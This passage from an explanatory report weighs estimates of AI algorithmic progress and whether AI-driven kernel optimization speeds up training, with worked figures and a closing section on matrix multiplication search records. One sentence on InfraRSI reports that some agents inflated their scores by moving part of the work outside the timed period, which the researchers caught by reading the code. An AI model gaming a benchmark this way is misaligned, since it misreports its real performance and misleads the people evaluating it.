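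Shorter number formats raise a chip's peak speed. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares training in a 4-bit format with the chip's 16-bit peak, so its utilization figures can exceed 100%. New hardware also raises the peak. In the Megatron Core tests, NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems processed about three times as many word fragments per second as the H100. Better training data and new model designs can reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability, even if the chips run no faster.

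### Yearly progress from all causes

Researchers often measure efficiency progress by how quickly the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training) needed for a given level of ability falls. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that it falls 10× per year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. Others give very different figures.

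| Estimate | Reduction per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Gundlach | 1.6× | Small models with fixed size and training data |
| Earlier Epoch AI estimate | 2.8× | Language models, excluding most later training stages |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | about 4× | All improvements to models and how they run |
| Anson Ho | 10× | All training, including later stages |
| MIRI, a research institute | about 60× | Compute needed to catch up with an existing model |

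The estimates differ partly because few companies publish how much compute they use. Benchmarks also go out of date, and some models may be trained to do well on them. Ho, who helped produce one of the estimates, adds that it assumed all companies have equally good software, and that correcting this could lower the rate by up to a factor of nine. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale to reduce some of these problems. It found somewhat faster progress than earlier work but broadly agreed with it. The high figure in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability.

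A high rate also does not require many new methods each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the design behind current language models. The advantage of this switch grows with scale. In one comparison, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at about 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Companies that train larger models therefore appear to become more efficient even if they keep the same method.

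A single kernel gain is small compared with any of these rates. Efficiency improves by 1% in about a day and a half at 10× per year, and in about eight days at 1.6× per year. KernelEvolve's 25% gain in training throughput would equal five weeks of progress at the faster rate and nearly six months at the slower one. This comparison is only a guide to size, because a faster kernel performs the same operations in less time, and its effect would count as additional compute, not better software, under most of these estimates.

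In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach separated the time saved by doing fewer operations from the time saved by everything else, including faster kernels. The data came from a contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Nearly all the time saved from 2024 to 2026 came from doing fewer operations. Everything else contributed only about 1.1× over the whole period. The starting program was already well optimized, so the contest may understate what kernels contributed in earlier years.

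Gundlach compared the cost of training GPT-2 XL in 2019, about $43,000 to $50,000, with the $672 that Andrej Karpathy spent training an equivalent model in 2024. Hardware had become about ten times cheaper for the same arithmetic, and Karpathy used about a third as many operations. That leaves a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 for better use of the chips. The inputs are very uncertain, and Gundlach warns that the true factor could be negligible or considerably larger.

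### Do these gains speed up AI progress?

The sceptical argument is that such gains are small and soon run out. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, expects that optimizing for particular hardware might make a hasty first version 20 times as fast, and that a further speedup of about 3× might still be available many months later. Such optimization cannot keep making training ten times as fast every two years, because utilization cannot exceed 100%. The utilization figures above support this view, since even perfect kernels would make those runs only 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast.

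Byrnes also thinks that some reported progress only makes up for losses elsewhere. Suppose a company runs at 60% utilization, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the chips spend longer exchanging data. If its engineers get back to 60%, the new system becomes 1.5 times as fast, but each chip does no more than it did before the purchase. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's 4× includes gains of this kind. Amodei thinks that leading companies regularly find many improvements, most of them around 1.2×, and that these accumulate. It is impossible to tell from the public figures who is right, because companies do not list the improvements.

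Repeated searches give smaller returns on at least one well-studied task. In work by He and colleagues, an agent that started from its own best attention kernel gained another 9.9% in one run and 4.2% in the next. The gains are therefore limited for each setup, but developers can keep finding more as chips and number formats change, as the low-precision kernels on the B200 show.

Davis makes a different objection, that AlphaEvolve can work on only a "remarkably narrow" range of problems. Davis notes that DeepMind could not extend AlphaTensor beyond matrix multiplication. Novikov and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, and they describe the gains so far as "moderate".

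The most reliable results come from tasks where scoring is exact and takes little compute. The tile-size rule could not change the answer, and a multiplication scheme is easy to check. However, *InfraRSI* shows that a search can also succeed when scoring is noisy and takes a lot of compute. Each test used several GPUs, and measured speeds varied by between 0.04% and more than 6%, depending on the machines. The language models were poor at predicting which changes would help. In one case, a model predicted a 2% gain from turning on the compiler, and the measured gain was 55%. Some agents also inflated their scores by moving part of the work outside the timed period, and the researchers discovered this by reading the code.

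Scoring would take far more GPU time on a large run. In one InfraRSI test, nine trials on eight GPUs took about three GPU-hours. Beam's 6,144 GPUs typically needed about 44 minutes after each restart to get back to 90% of normal speed, so a single trial there would use about 4,500 GPU-hours. Engineers can test most changes on fewer chips, but those tests will miss some problems that appear at full scale.

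Those who expect a larger effect put more weight on the engineering time saved. Novikov and colleagues argue that a search lasting days instead of months frees kernel engineers for harder problems. The costs can be low. The median megakernel by He and colleagues took 14.7 hours of agent time and cost $177. At $3.44 per GPU-hour, a typical price for an H100 in 2024, $177 buys 51 GPU-hours. If the kernel makes a server 1.11 times as fast, it saves about 10% of the server's time and recovers its cost after about three weeks on one GPU.

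Beam's pretraining took about 3.2 million GPU-hours, so a 1% saving would be worth more than $100,000 at the same price, but the run would finish only about five hours sooner. Savings of this size are a good reason to use automated search, but they do little to bring forward the next model. Freeing engineers could matter more if a shortage of their time is slowing research, but the companies' estimates of time saved do not show how much more research gets done.

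Quick retuning is a stronger argument, because a good setting for one chip can be a bad one for another. In the *InfraRSI* tests, splitting each matrix product between two chips made training 24% faster on NVIDIA's H20 but 4% slower on the H100. Using 8-bit numbers in attention helped on the H20 but hurt on the H200. AVO's agent adapted its kernel to another form of attention in 30 minutes, and KernelEvolve writes code for chips that were absent from public models' training data. These systems could shorten the period in which a new chip runs poorly, even if they do not raise the utilization that companies eventually reach.

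Improving many components at once can also overcome the limit Amdahl's law sets on the gain from any single kernel. Novikov and colleagues now describe AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure, but they give no combined gain for training. *ForgeTrain* offers better evidence, because its agent could change the whole program. It gained 5% to 18% over Megatron-LM, which is useful but well short of a doubling. Single kernels, by comparison, gained an average of 1.6% over expert libraries.

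The most ambitious argument is that these systems improve the models that run them. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models, and it has already shortened Gemini's training. This feedback is weak so far. If a 1% faster training run allowed 1% more searching, and the gains rose in proportion, the next saving would be 1.01%. Novikov and colleagues also write that each round takes months.

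The loop would be much stronger if AI systems could automate all of AI research. Ho explains that progress would then keep accelerating if each doubling of research effort more than doubled the efficiency of AI software. Existing estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. Faster kernels could contribute by letting the same chips run more experiments, but only until those chips approach their peak speed. Continued acceleration would have to come from changes that aren't limited by that peak, such as better training methods. The searches for kernels and multiplication schemes provide little evidence of how well AI systems find such changes.

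### Progress on hard search problems

The mathematical cases show that a problem can be hard in general and still allow progress in particular instances. Finding the smallest number of terms for a tensor is NP-hard, but that result is about methods that work efficiently for every tensor and does not determine how hard a particular small tensor is. Matrix multiplication tensors also have many symmetries, which some searches use to reduce the number of possibilities.

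Most records fell by small amounts. For example, several teams successively lowered the number of multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 93. These searches cannot prove that a scheme is the best possible, so although they have failed to get below 23 multiplications for 3 × 3 matrices, it is still unknown whether 22 is impossible or just very hard to find.

Making small changes one at a time can also miss large gains, such as the largest one in *InfraRSI*. Training ran out of memory when the agent stopped recomputing intermediate results, and it hung when the agent turned on the compiler. Both changes worked once the agent also switched off a third feature and rewrote the attention code. This combination reached 2.75×, while a simpler agent that changed its best program a little at a time got no further than 1.29×.

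The difference is even larger for the exponent of matrix multiplication. Two rounds of tuning in 2026 lowered its upper bound by 0.00018 in total, and OpenAI's proof then lowered it by 0.121 with a different approach.
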